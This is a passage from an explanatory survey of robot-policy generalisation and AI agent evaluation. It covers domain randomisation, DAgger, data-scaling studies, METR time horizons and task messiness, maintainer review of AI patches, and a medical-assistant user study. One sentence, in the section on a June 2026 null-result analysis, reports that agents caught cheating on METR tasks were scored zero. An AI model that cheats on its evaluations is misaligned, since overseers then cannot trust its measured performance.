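A policy trained at one grey table cannot learn which features of the table matter. Engineers can vary the table in a simulator or record demonstrations in many more places. They can also let the robot make mistakes and show it how to recover. This teaches it about more positions of the arm and the mug but doesn't expose it to new kitchens.

### Random settings in a simulator

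In domain randomisation, a simulator draws its settings at random at the start of each episode (one attempt at the task), and a single policy learns to succeed across all of them. Let $\xi$ stand for the settings, such as colours, lighting, camera position and friction, and let $p(\xi)$ be the distribution that the engineers choose. Training looks for

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi_\theta,\,\xi)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

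Here $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions produced when the policy $\pi_\theta$ acts in a simulator with settings $\xi$, and $r$ is the reward at each step. The hope is that the policy will handle a real kitchen as if it were one more random draw, even if none of the simulated scenes was realistic. Because the objective is an average, a policy can score well while failing at rare settings.

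In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) randomised only what the robot saw. They trained a network to locate objects in crude simulated images with random textures, lights, camera positions and distractor objects. On real images the network was accurate to about 1.5 cm, and a robot that used it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some of them in heavy clutter. Conventional software planned the arm's movements, so the result doesn't show that learned movements would transfer as well.

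In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI (2019) also randomised the physics. Training began with a single fixed simulation, and an automatic procedure then adjusted the range of each setting. At intervals, it fixed one setting at the edge of its range, measured the policy's performance there, and widened the range if the policy did well or narrowed it if the policy did poorly. The training amounted to about 13,000 years of simulated practice.

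An ordinary program worked out the moves, and the policy had to carry them out. In ten attempts on a real hand with one difficult scramble, the best policy completed at least half of the solution six times and all of it twice. A policy trained with ranges chosen by hand never got halfway, but it had also trained for much less time. The cube in these attempts had sensors that reported the angles of its faces. When the system estimated the angles from camera images instead, it got halfway twice and never finished.

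Training on wide ranges of conditions can make a policy too cautious. A gripper that squeezes a 300-gram mug from two sides needs a force of at least $W/2\mu$, where $W$ is the mug's weight and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. If $\mu$ varies from 0.2 to 0.8 in training, the force needed varies from 7.4 to 1.8 newtons. A policy that can't tell the mugs apart has to use 7.4 newtons for all of them, four times what the least slippery mug needs. If some of the mugs are paper cups that collapse at 5 newtons, no single force works for all of them.

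A policy with a memory can do better, because it can detect the mug slipping and tighten its grip. OpenAI's policy had such a memory. When the researchers erased it partway through a simulated attempt, the hand slowed down for a while and then recovered, which suggests the policy was using the memory to adjust to the physics of that attempt.

Randomisation also can't cover what the simulator leaves out, such as a dishcloth if the simulator handles only rigid objects. Even so, a robot can cope with some conditions that weren't in its training. OpenAI put a rubber glove on the hand, tied two of its fingers together and covered it with a blanket, and it still managed most of the individual moves, though less well than usual. But these successes don't show which other new conditions would make it fail.

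### Correcting the robot's own mistakes

Imitation errors compound because the demonstrations don't show what to do after a wrong move. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proposed a direct answer, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. After training a first policy on ordinary demonstrations, the engineers

1. let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches;
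2. ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one;
3. add these answers to all the earlier data and train again, then repeat.

The policy then trains on the situations that it causes itself. Suppose that it errs on a share $\varepsilon$ of those, and that a single wrong move costs at most $u$ if the expert takes over afterwards. The extra cost of a task with $T$ steps is then at most about

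$$u\,\varepsilon\,T$$

The bound under DAgger grows in proportion to the length of the task, whereas the bound for ordinary imitation grows with its square. In the earlier example of a 200-step task with a 0.1% error rate, a robot that never recovers spends 18.8 steps off course on average. If the expert could always recover within five steps, the bound under DAgger would be one step.

Ross and colleagues found that a policy trained only on recordings of good driving in a racing game kept falling off the track no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were all alike. The policy trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

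The guarantee assumes that an expert can supply the right action for any situation, but it is awkward for a person to specify joint movements without controlling the arm. A partly trained policy can also break things during training. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2019) addresses both problems by letting a person take over when the robot seems about to make a mistake, then training the policy on what the person does.

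Researchers have since built on this idea in reinforcement learning on real robots. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined human corrections with a reward for completing the task. Their robots reached nearly perfect success rates on difficult assembly and handling tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of practice on each.

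Physical Intelligence applied a related method to $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (2025), a successor to π0.5. A second network estimates how far an attempt is from success, and the training procedure uses these estimates to mark each action as better or worse than expected. The policy learns from the marked actions, and when deployed it receives the "better" mark as an input. The company reports that the method more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures.

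All these robots had practised the tasks they were tested on. Practice makes a robot more reliable in places where it can practise, but corrections collected in one kitchen don't show it what another kitchen looks like.

### More places or more demonstrations

Engineers who record demonstrations by hand have to choose between recording more in the same kitchen and moving to a new one. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared these options in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, which a person can carry into ordinary rooms without a robot, and ran more than 15,000 tests on a real arm.

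Most of the data came from two tasks. In one, the robot had to tip a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it had to place a computer mouse on its pad. Testers scored each stage without knowing which policy they were watching, and the researchers scaled the totals so that a perfect score was 1. Some tests changed only the room or only the objects, but in the results below both were new to the policy.

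We can compare the published scores for different numbers of places while keeping the total number of demonstrations at about 450. Each place had its own objects.

| Training places | Demonstrations in each | Score, pouring | Score, mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 110 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | about 55 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 16 | about 28 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 32 | about 14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Using eight times as many demonstrations in the same 32 places raised the scores only to 0.88 and 0.92, slightly lower than with four times as many. Lin and colleagues recommend about 50 demonstrations per place for tasks of this difficulty. They also tried recording several objects in each room, which helped when there were few rooms but made almost no difference with 16 rooms.

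They found that the distance from a perfect score shrinks roughly as a power of the number of places. For the mouse task, a fit to the published scores gives

$$1-S\approx1.26\,N^{-0.68}$$

where $S$ is the score and $N$ is the number of places. Each doubling of $N$ removes about 38% of the remaining distance. By this rule a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, a prediction that the researchers left for others to test.

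That prediction is fragile because it comes from a straight line fitted to six points that follow a curve. Going from one place to two barely reduced the distance, from 0.88 to 0.85, while going from 16 to 32 cut it from 0.21 to 0.08. The formula also assumes that more places could eventually remove every error, but some errors may have other causes.

The practical result is better supported. In eight new places, policies for two further tasks, trained on 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, succeeded 87.5% of the time at folding towels and 90% at unplugging chargers. Four people had collected the data in one afternoon. Pouring, tested with closed bottles, succeeded 85% of the time and the mouse task 92.5%, with 40 attempts per task. The pouring average includes one room where only two of five attempts succeeded.

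Two features of the set-up made these results easier to achieve. The only camera was on the robot's wrist, so moving to a new room didn't change the camera's position relative to the gripper. In simulated tests, changes to an external camera are among the most damaging. The policy also started from a large pretrained image model. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch on the pouring data, it scored 0.03 instead of 0.90. Each policy could do only one task, so these results don't show how many places a robot would need to learn from before it could do the full range of kitchen jobs.

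### Changing one factor at a time

Varying training conditions at random may still waste effort if a policy can combine what it has learned separately. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* with a robot that put a fork in a container. They varied the type of fork, its position, the type of container, and the table's height and surface. Four values for each of these five factors make 1,024 combinations.

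The researchers compared two ways of covering all the values with few combinations. In L, they changed one factor at a time, always starting from the same scene. In Stair, they also changed one factor at a time but kept the earlier changes, so the scene drifted further from where it began. Both methods covered every value in 16 combinations, and the researchers recorded ten demonstrations of each combination.

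They then tested the L policy on pairs of values that it had seen only separately. It succeeded in 59 of 90 cases, compared with 22 for a policy trained on the same number of demonstrations from one unchanging scene. Both policies had also trained on BridgeData V2, a large existing collection of robot demonstrations. Without it, the L policy succeeded in only 28 cases. So the robot recombined factors, but it needed both the planned variation and the broad earlier data.

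Some factors combined much better than others. Combining a new fork with a new table surface worked in eight of nine cases, but combining a new fork position with a new table height worked in only two. A new surface doesn't change the required movement, while a fork both further away and higher up needs a grasp that no demonstration contained. The additive assumption behind one-at-a-time collection is least safe for changes that affect the movement, and Gao and colleagues suggest covering combinations of these changes more thoroughly.

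The harder test took place in two other kitchens, with new counters, lighting and surrounding objects. In some attempts, the fork, the container or the table height was also different.

| How the demonstrations varied | With BridgeData V2 | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Stair | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| L | 24 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| No variation | 1 of 40 | not tested |

Stair also did best in simulation when all five factors varied, probably because it includes more varied combinations for the same effort. The difference between Stair and L is less certain on the real robot, because each entry comes from one trained policy and the 11 successes without BridgeData V2 all happened in the same kitchen.

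*Scale Up Strategically* (2026) adapts this set-up by concentrating on the factors that influence a policy least. It ranks colour as the most dominant factor, followed by the object, its spatial relation to other things, the verb in the instruction and size. It then selects factors from the bottom of this list.

### π0.5 in unseen homes

Black and colleagues trained π0.5 on data from many sources and places. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training came from mobile robots doing household tasks in about 100 homes. The rest came from other robots, simpler laboratory set-ups and the web, including captioned pictures and questions about images.

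To measure the effect of those homes, the researchers trained versions of the model on household data from between 3 and 104 locations. Performance on jobs such as putting dishes in the sink generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well in the test homes as one trained on recordings from those same homes. Versions trained without the broader mixture of data did clearly worse, even one trained on data from the test homes.

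Lin and colleagues' 32 places and these 104 aren't directly comparable, because Lin and colleagues trained a separate policy for each short task, while the other study trained a single model for many tasks. But in both studies, adding new places kept helping after more demonstrations in familiar places would have stopped helping.

These are the developer's own results, mostly from rooms furnished to resemble homes, with a final demonstration in three real homes. Tests by outside researchers have had more mixed results. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, π0.5 did best overall but still failed almost every time when eight things changed at once.

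### When training includes the changes in the test

A policy can score well on varied scenes either because it has learned something general or because it was trained on those variations. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives results that help to separate the two. Qwen-RobotManip is a vision-language-action model from Alibaba, trained on about 38,100 hours of manipulation data. Roughly two-thirds of that data was made from 1,933 hours of video of human hands, using software to replace the hands with 15 different pairs of robot arms. Because the same footage was reused for different arms, the data varies far more in robots than in rooms.

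The model expresses movements relative to the camera, so movements that look alike in the picture have similar numbers on any robot. One version also receives a record of the robot's recent actions. During training, the team took this record from a random point in the same demonstration to keep the model from simply copying its last action, as driving policies trained by imitation tend to do.

Qwen-RobotManip scored 89.0% overall on LIBERO-Plus, an altered version of the LIBERO tasks, and 91.4% with the record of actions. Its LIBERO training used only ordinary scenes. The same network without pretraining on robot data scored 78.3%, although the two were within a point of each other on ordinary LIBERO. Pretraining raised success from 70.4% to 87.2% when the camera changed and from 44.9% to 75.5% when the starting pose changed. It barely affected success under changed lighting, which the underlying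 vision and language model could already handle.

The clearest comparison comes from RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated two-arm tasks. Its varied scenes change the background, lighting, clutter and table height all at once. The table gives success rates on plain and varied scenes, first for policies whose training data matched the test and then for policies trained only on plain scenes.

| Model | Matched training: plain / varied | Plain training only: plain / varied |
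|---|---|---|
| Qwen network without robot pretraining | 88.7% / 88.4% | 71.6% / 22.6% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% / 76.8% | 73.1% / 47.9% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 93.4% / 92.5% | 73.2% / 62.6% |
| Qwen-RobotManip with record of actions | 93.7% / 94.0% | 84.7% / 69.4% |

With matched training, the network that had never learned from other robot data looks better than π0.5. When the varied scenes are removed from its training, its score on those scenes falls by 66 points. Its score on plain scenes also falls, by 17 points, so the matched data must have helped in ways beyond practice on the test's variations. Subtracting the 17 points leaves 49 as a rough estimate of what the network gained by training on the same changes that appear in the test. The same subtraction gives 19 points for π0.5 and 10 for Qwen-RobotManip, or 16 when Qwen-RobotManip has the record of actions.

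Clutter caused most of the drop in performance for the network without robot pretraining. When the researchers added only stray objects, its success rate fell from 71.6% to 24.6%, while Qwen-RobotManip's fell from 73.2% to 61.3%. Training on broad robot data seems to teach a policy to ignore irrelevant objects, which fine-tuning on tidy scenes cannot do.

The Qwen Team also ran tests on a real two-armed robot, with unfamiliar objects, cluttered backgrounds and, in one task, a disco light. Qwen-RobotManip succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts and π0.5 in 15. The team chose the tasks and collected the 22.9 hours of demonstrations used for fine-tuning, so an outside comparison is stronger evidence. On RoboChallenge, a benchmark of 30 real-robot tasks run by another organisation, the team reports a success rate of 45%, compared with 37% for the runner-up and 18% for π0.5. Qwen-RobotManip never opened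 the benchmark's drawer, which the runner-up opened nine times in ten. RoboChallenge also supplies demonstrations of its tasks, so it measures skill at those tasks more than the ability to cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

Long tasks that are absent from training remain hard for all these models. In simulated kitchens, Qwen-RobotManip completed 14.9% of them, compared with 5.4% for the best competing model and 1.2% for π0.5.

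### One demonstration from the new viewpoint

If engineers can't prepare a robot for every kitchen, they could adjust it on arrival. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, did this for π0.5 with a single demonstration of each task, recorded from the new camera position. Their simplest method leaves the model as it is and rescales the features $F$ that its image encoder produces:

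$$\hat F=(1+\gamma)\odot F+\beta$$

The symbol $\odot$ means each feature has its own multiplier. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have 2,048 numbers each, so adaptation changes about 4,000 numbers in a model with billions. A second method makes small changes inside the image encoder, using 4.7 million numbers. The table gives success rates on altered LIBERO tasks.

| Change | π0.5 before | After rescaling features | After changing the encoder |
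|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 48.5% | 87.1% | 90.8% |
| Lighting | 96.2% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| Background texture | 96.0% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Image noise | 93.5% | 93.6% | 94.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the policy still had the skills to do the tasks from the new viewpoint, and that moving the camera had only misaligned its visual input with what it had learned to do. The correction's success supports this, because 4,000 numbers are unlikely to be enough to teach a policy 40 tasks from scratch. A standard fine-tuning method that adjusted 467 million numbers did no better, at 90.3%.

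Almost all of the gain is in the camera tests, and it comes from training on the tested change itself. Broader practice with altered viewpoints helped less in the same comparison. OpenVLA-OFT's score rose from 50.3% to 65.2% after fine-tuning on the varied scenes of LIBERO-Plus, though it is a different and weaker policy than π0.5. The adapted π0.5 also had a demonstration of every task it was tested on, so the results don't show that one demonstration of putting a mug in the sink would help the robot load the dishwasher from the same viewpoint.

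The researchers repeated the procedure on a real arm with five tasks and report consistent success, but they give no before-and-after success rates. A few minutes of demonstration could still be an easy fix for an installer who has to mount a camera in a slightly different place, but someone has to notice that the camera is the problem and be there to show the robot what to do.

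## Software agents in real work

Software agents read files, run commands and write code, so they don't face problems with lighting or camera placement, but their tests are still tidier than their work. A test usually describes one problem in full and uses a program to mark the answer, while a task at work may come with a two-line description and a colleague who decides whether the result is good enough.

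### Measuring tasks by how long people take

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compare AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. The researchers, most of them at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. The team timed skilled people on most of the tasks and had each agent attempt every task about eight times. For each agent they then fitted the curve

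$$p(t)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\,\log_2\frac{h}{t}\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of success at a task that takes people time $t$, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted parameters. When $t=h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average $\beta$ of roughly 0.6 on these tasks, so each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{0.6}\approx1.8$. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 36 seconds. The 36-second figure extrapolates well beyond the data. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

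METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, which means it is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. The agent itself usually finishes much faster than a person would, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work alone. Its chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must separate the tasks it always completes from those it never does.

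Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The test can no longer reliably measure the best agents. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The chart had no newer entry by early September. Estimates below that limit are also imprecise. The January note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

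### Horizons outside software

A horizon measured on programming tasks is a poor guide to performance on other work. METR applied a similar method to published results from nine benchmarks. In programming, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of between 50 minutes and a little over 200. On tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of these computer-use benchmarks, had found that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures it examined. The horizon for computer use was growing about as fast as the one for programming but was about two years behind it. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

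Even a strong language model can have a short horizon on physical tasks. METR's January 2026 note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Computer use has improved since METR made its comparison, so the ratio of 40 to 100 may be out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures are OpenAI's own and come from a newer version of the benchmark. They can't be used to update the ratio, because converting a percentage score into a horizon requires knowing how long people take on the same tasks.

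In some domains, length hardly predicts difficulty. METR found that Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. A longer video contains more irrelevant footage, but the question may still depend on only a few moments. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 video questions and found that even the length of the relevant footage made little or no difference. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

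### What makes a task messy

Kwa and colleagues suspected that agents struggle more with real work than with tests because tests leave out some of its awkward features. They listed 16 of these "messiness" factors and recorded which ones were present in each of the 104 tasks from their two collections of longer tasks. The table groups the factors by the kind of difficulty they cause.

| Difficulty | Factors |
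|---|---|
| Mistakes are costly | A limited resource; a starting state that is hard to restore; likely irreversible mistakes; opponents that exploit weaknesses |
| Events are hard to control or explain | Surroundings that change by themselves; effects with unclear causes; coordination in real time |
| Success is hard to recognise | No fully automatic scoring; unstated scoring rules; an implied purpose beyond the stated goal; no supplied way to check an answer |
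| The agent lacks knowledge or a routine | A need to seek out information; a novel situation |
| The agent has to change itself | Changes to its own code or tools; lasting improvement of its own abilities |
| The task comes from real work | A real problem that nobody has simplified |

A resource counts as limited only if the agent can use it up, as with a fixed number of guesses. A task counts as having irreversible mistakes if a practitioner at the 20th percentile of skill would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score in the first half of the work. Surroundings count as changing only if they change even when the agent does nothing, and in ways that affect success.

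A task's messiness score is the number of factors present. To separate messiness from length, the researchers subtracted the success rate that the horizon curve predicts from the observed rate and fitted a straight line to the difference. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points. For two tasks that each take people an hour, the line predicts that agents will succeed about 24 points less often at one with three more factors. Messiness explained a quarter of the variation that length did not explain ($R^2=0.251$).

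The tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The regression's straight line can't extend that far, because going from 3.2 to 12 would lower the predicted success rate by 71 points, more than many agents' entire rate. The regression shows that messiness matters among fairly tidy tasks, but it can't be used to predict how agents will do on very messy ones.

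Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half of the collection.

The researchers chose factors they expected to make tasks harder and to matter for models of the time. They acknowledge that this probably exaggerates the effect, and that the score may work less well for much later models.

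One of their experiments had the opposite result. In the original task, o1 had to search a set of folders to answer a question about "the AR report". The researchers replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones and told the agent only that one of the documents held the answer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the words "AR report", found nothing because the document used the name "ARA report", and then guessed. Without that cue, it searched more broadly. The comparison involved about a hundred runs of one task, so chance could explain part of the rise. Still, it shows how a change that makes a task harder for people can remove a detail that misleads an agent.

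### A search that found little

In June 2026, an analyst with access to METR's tasks published a mostly null result. The analyst had GPT-5.4 explore each task with the tools an agent would have, then grade it on about 25 yes-or-no properties, such as whether an agent could check its own score with little effort, whether it could undo its mistakes, and whether known methods were enough to solve the task. The analyst then compared these grades with how far four agents' success rates departed from the horizon curve. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

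Before running the full analysis, the analyst picked the three properties that seemed most promising. Their effects were small, one was in the wrong direction, and the confidence intervals were wide. In a larger set of properties, only one had a significant effect in the expected direction. Agents did better when known methods were enough, but this was barely significant, and only on one of three measures.

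The analyst still believes that agents are much stronger at some kinds of task than others, and mostly blames the data and method for not showing this clearly. All the tasks are software problems that can be graded automatically, so they may not vary enough to show what makes other work hard. The analyst checked only some of GPT-5.4's grades, and a yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of qualities such as novelty. Agents caught cheating received a score of zero, even on tasks they might have been able to do honestly.

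The two analyses don't directly contradict each other. Kwa and colleagues added up 16 factors, and a sum can reveal a pattern even if each factor's effect is too small to detect alone. They also studied earlier agents and chose their factors partly based on those agents' weaknesses. Still, the null result makes it risky to use a checklist of task properties to predict where a current agent will fail.

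### What the maintainers already knew

A task's difficulty depends on what the worker already knows, as well as on the factors in the checklist. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. A software package's maintainers, who decide which changes go into its code, may recognise a bug because they have seen a similar one. They may also know whether their organisation prefers a quick repair or a thorough one.

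To measure the effect of such knowledge, the researchers recorded how long the maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories took to solve recent problems from it. They then gave some of those problems to outside contractors.

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | about 5.5 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
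| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 |

The contractor's solution to problem 8 still needed changes before the maintainers could use it. The contractor who did the second part of problem 9 worked on a slightly different version.

Problem 11 required simple comments in ten Python files. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all released in 2024, did not complete it in any of 30 runs. At that time o1 had a horizon of about 39 minutes. With the average $\beta$ of 0.6, the curve gives o1 an 86% chance of success if the task's length is taken as the maintainer's five minutes, but only 32% if it is taken as the contractor's 93 minutes. All of o1's attempts failed, so the contractor's time gave the closer prediction, though it was still too high.

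The contractors struggled because they often didn't know the tools and techniques used in the repository. The agents knew these but had trouble with the wider context of the code. But they could consistently add a missing step that created a folder in one part of a data pipeline, a task that needed little knowledge of the rest.

METR therefore advises comparing a horizon with the work of a new employee or a freelance contractor. At the ratios in the table, eight hours of a newcomer's work corresponds to between 26 and 87 minutes of a maintainer's. This conversion is rough because it comes from four problems in one repository.

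Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, makes a similar point about email. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and a language model can write one in seconds. But a model asked to answer a job offer may not know whether the recipient wants the job or has time for an interview. If the email follows up on a conversation, the model may not know what the two people discussed. Access to a calendar solves only part of the problem. Recording every conversation would solve more of it, but would raise privacy and security concerns.

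This is the same problem as in the dishwasher example, but in an office. In the clutter experiments with missing names, the needed information was elsewhere in the prompt. Here it may exist only in somebody's memory, in which case no method of managing the agent's context can help, because the agent never received the information.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Programming benchmarks usually grade an agent's work by running tests on the code. The tests can show that the code works in the cases they cover, but a maintainer also has to read it, check that it fits the project and keep it working for years.

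METR's *Research Update* compared test results with human review on 18 real problems from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the solutions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing solution, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original maintainers had needed for the whole job.

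That study was small, and its reviewers didn't maintain the projects. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). The patches came from five models released between 2024 and 2025 and addressed 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real open-source problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

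The reviewers also assessed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still 24.2 percentage points below their automated scores on average (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points before it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests would not have gone into the projects.

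When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models' scores were still about half their automated ones, so fussiness over small details doesn't explain the gap. Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere or didn't properly solve the problem.

The stricter standard greatly shortens the time horizon. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes by the automated tests and about eight minutes by the maintainers' decisions. These figures are less reliable than the acceptance rates because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths.

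The comparison was unfair to the agents because each had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The review was also lenient in one way, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

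It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### Newer agents

The newest model in METR's review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Some newer benchmarks try to measure the qualities that maintainers look for. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark for which more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The scoring covers whether the code works, the quality of the agent's tests, whether the agent changes only what it should, and how well it follows the project's standards. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has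 a commercial interest in how people measure such agents.

LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 first in October 2026, with a score of 54.6 on 100 tasks. The score combines test results with ratings of code quality, and it suggests that the strongest agents still fall well short of these standards. It isn't the percentage of patches that maintainers would accept, and it can't show whether the gap METR measured has narrowed.

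Agents can also be useful without producing finished patches, if they save their users time. An earlier METR trial found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced open-source developers slower. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and thinks developers probably gain more from them now. But it calls the new measurements unreliable, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Those who stayed away may be the ones who benefit most, which would make the tools look less useful than they are. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it had trouble measuring the time of people who ran several agents at once.

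### When a person has to supply the facts

The usefulness of an assistant's advice depends on what the user tells it and what the user does with the answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested both steps with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and each participant had to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while those in a control group used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search or their own knowledge.

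When researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the participants who used the models. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants who used them did so in less than 44.2%, about as often as the control group.

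The transcripts show where the information went missing:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, performance fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so the larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

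Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant added further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

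Participants then had to choose among the conditions the models suggested, an average of 2.21 per conversation. Only 34.0% of these suggestions were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers, which is little better than choosing from the suggestions at random. A plausible wrong diagnosis is a distractor that people without medical training find hard to rule out.

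Ordinary tests didn't predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about the same conditions while participants using them scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to those of the participants.

The three models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions. The user's knowledge probably matters too. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026) reports a trial with 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which symptoms to mention and can judge a suggested diagnosis, which may be why they benefited when the general public did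 not. But the two trials used different cases, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of medical training.

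## Detecting unfamiliar situations and restricting where a system operates

Most of the remedies so far are meant to make a system work in more conditions. Engineers can instead build it to recognise an unfamiliar situation and then decline to answer, ask a person or stop. They can also decide in advance where it may run. For example, a robot that leaves an unfamiliar mug on the counter fails to finish its job but avoids breaking the mug.

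### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Out-of-distribution detection usually works like this:

1. The system computes a number that measures how much an input differs from the training data.
2. It compares this number with a threshold, which the engineers have set so that, say, 5% of ordinary inputs exceed it.
3. It handles inputs below the threshold as usual and does something else with the rest, such as passing them to a person.

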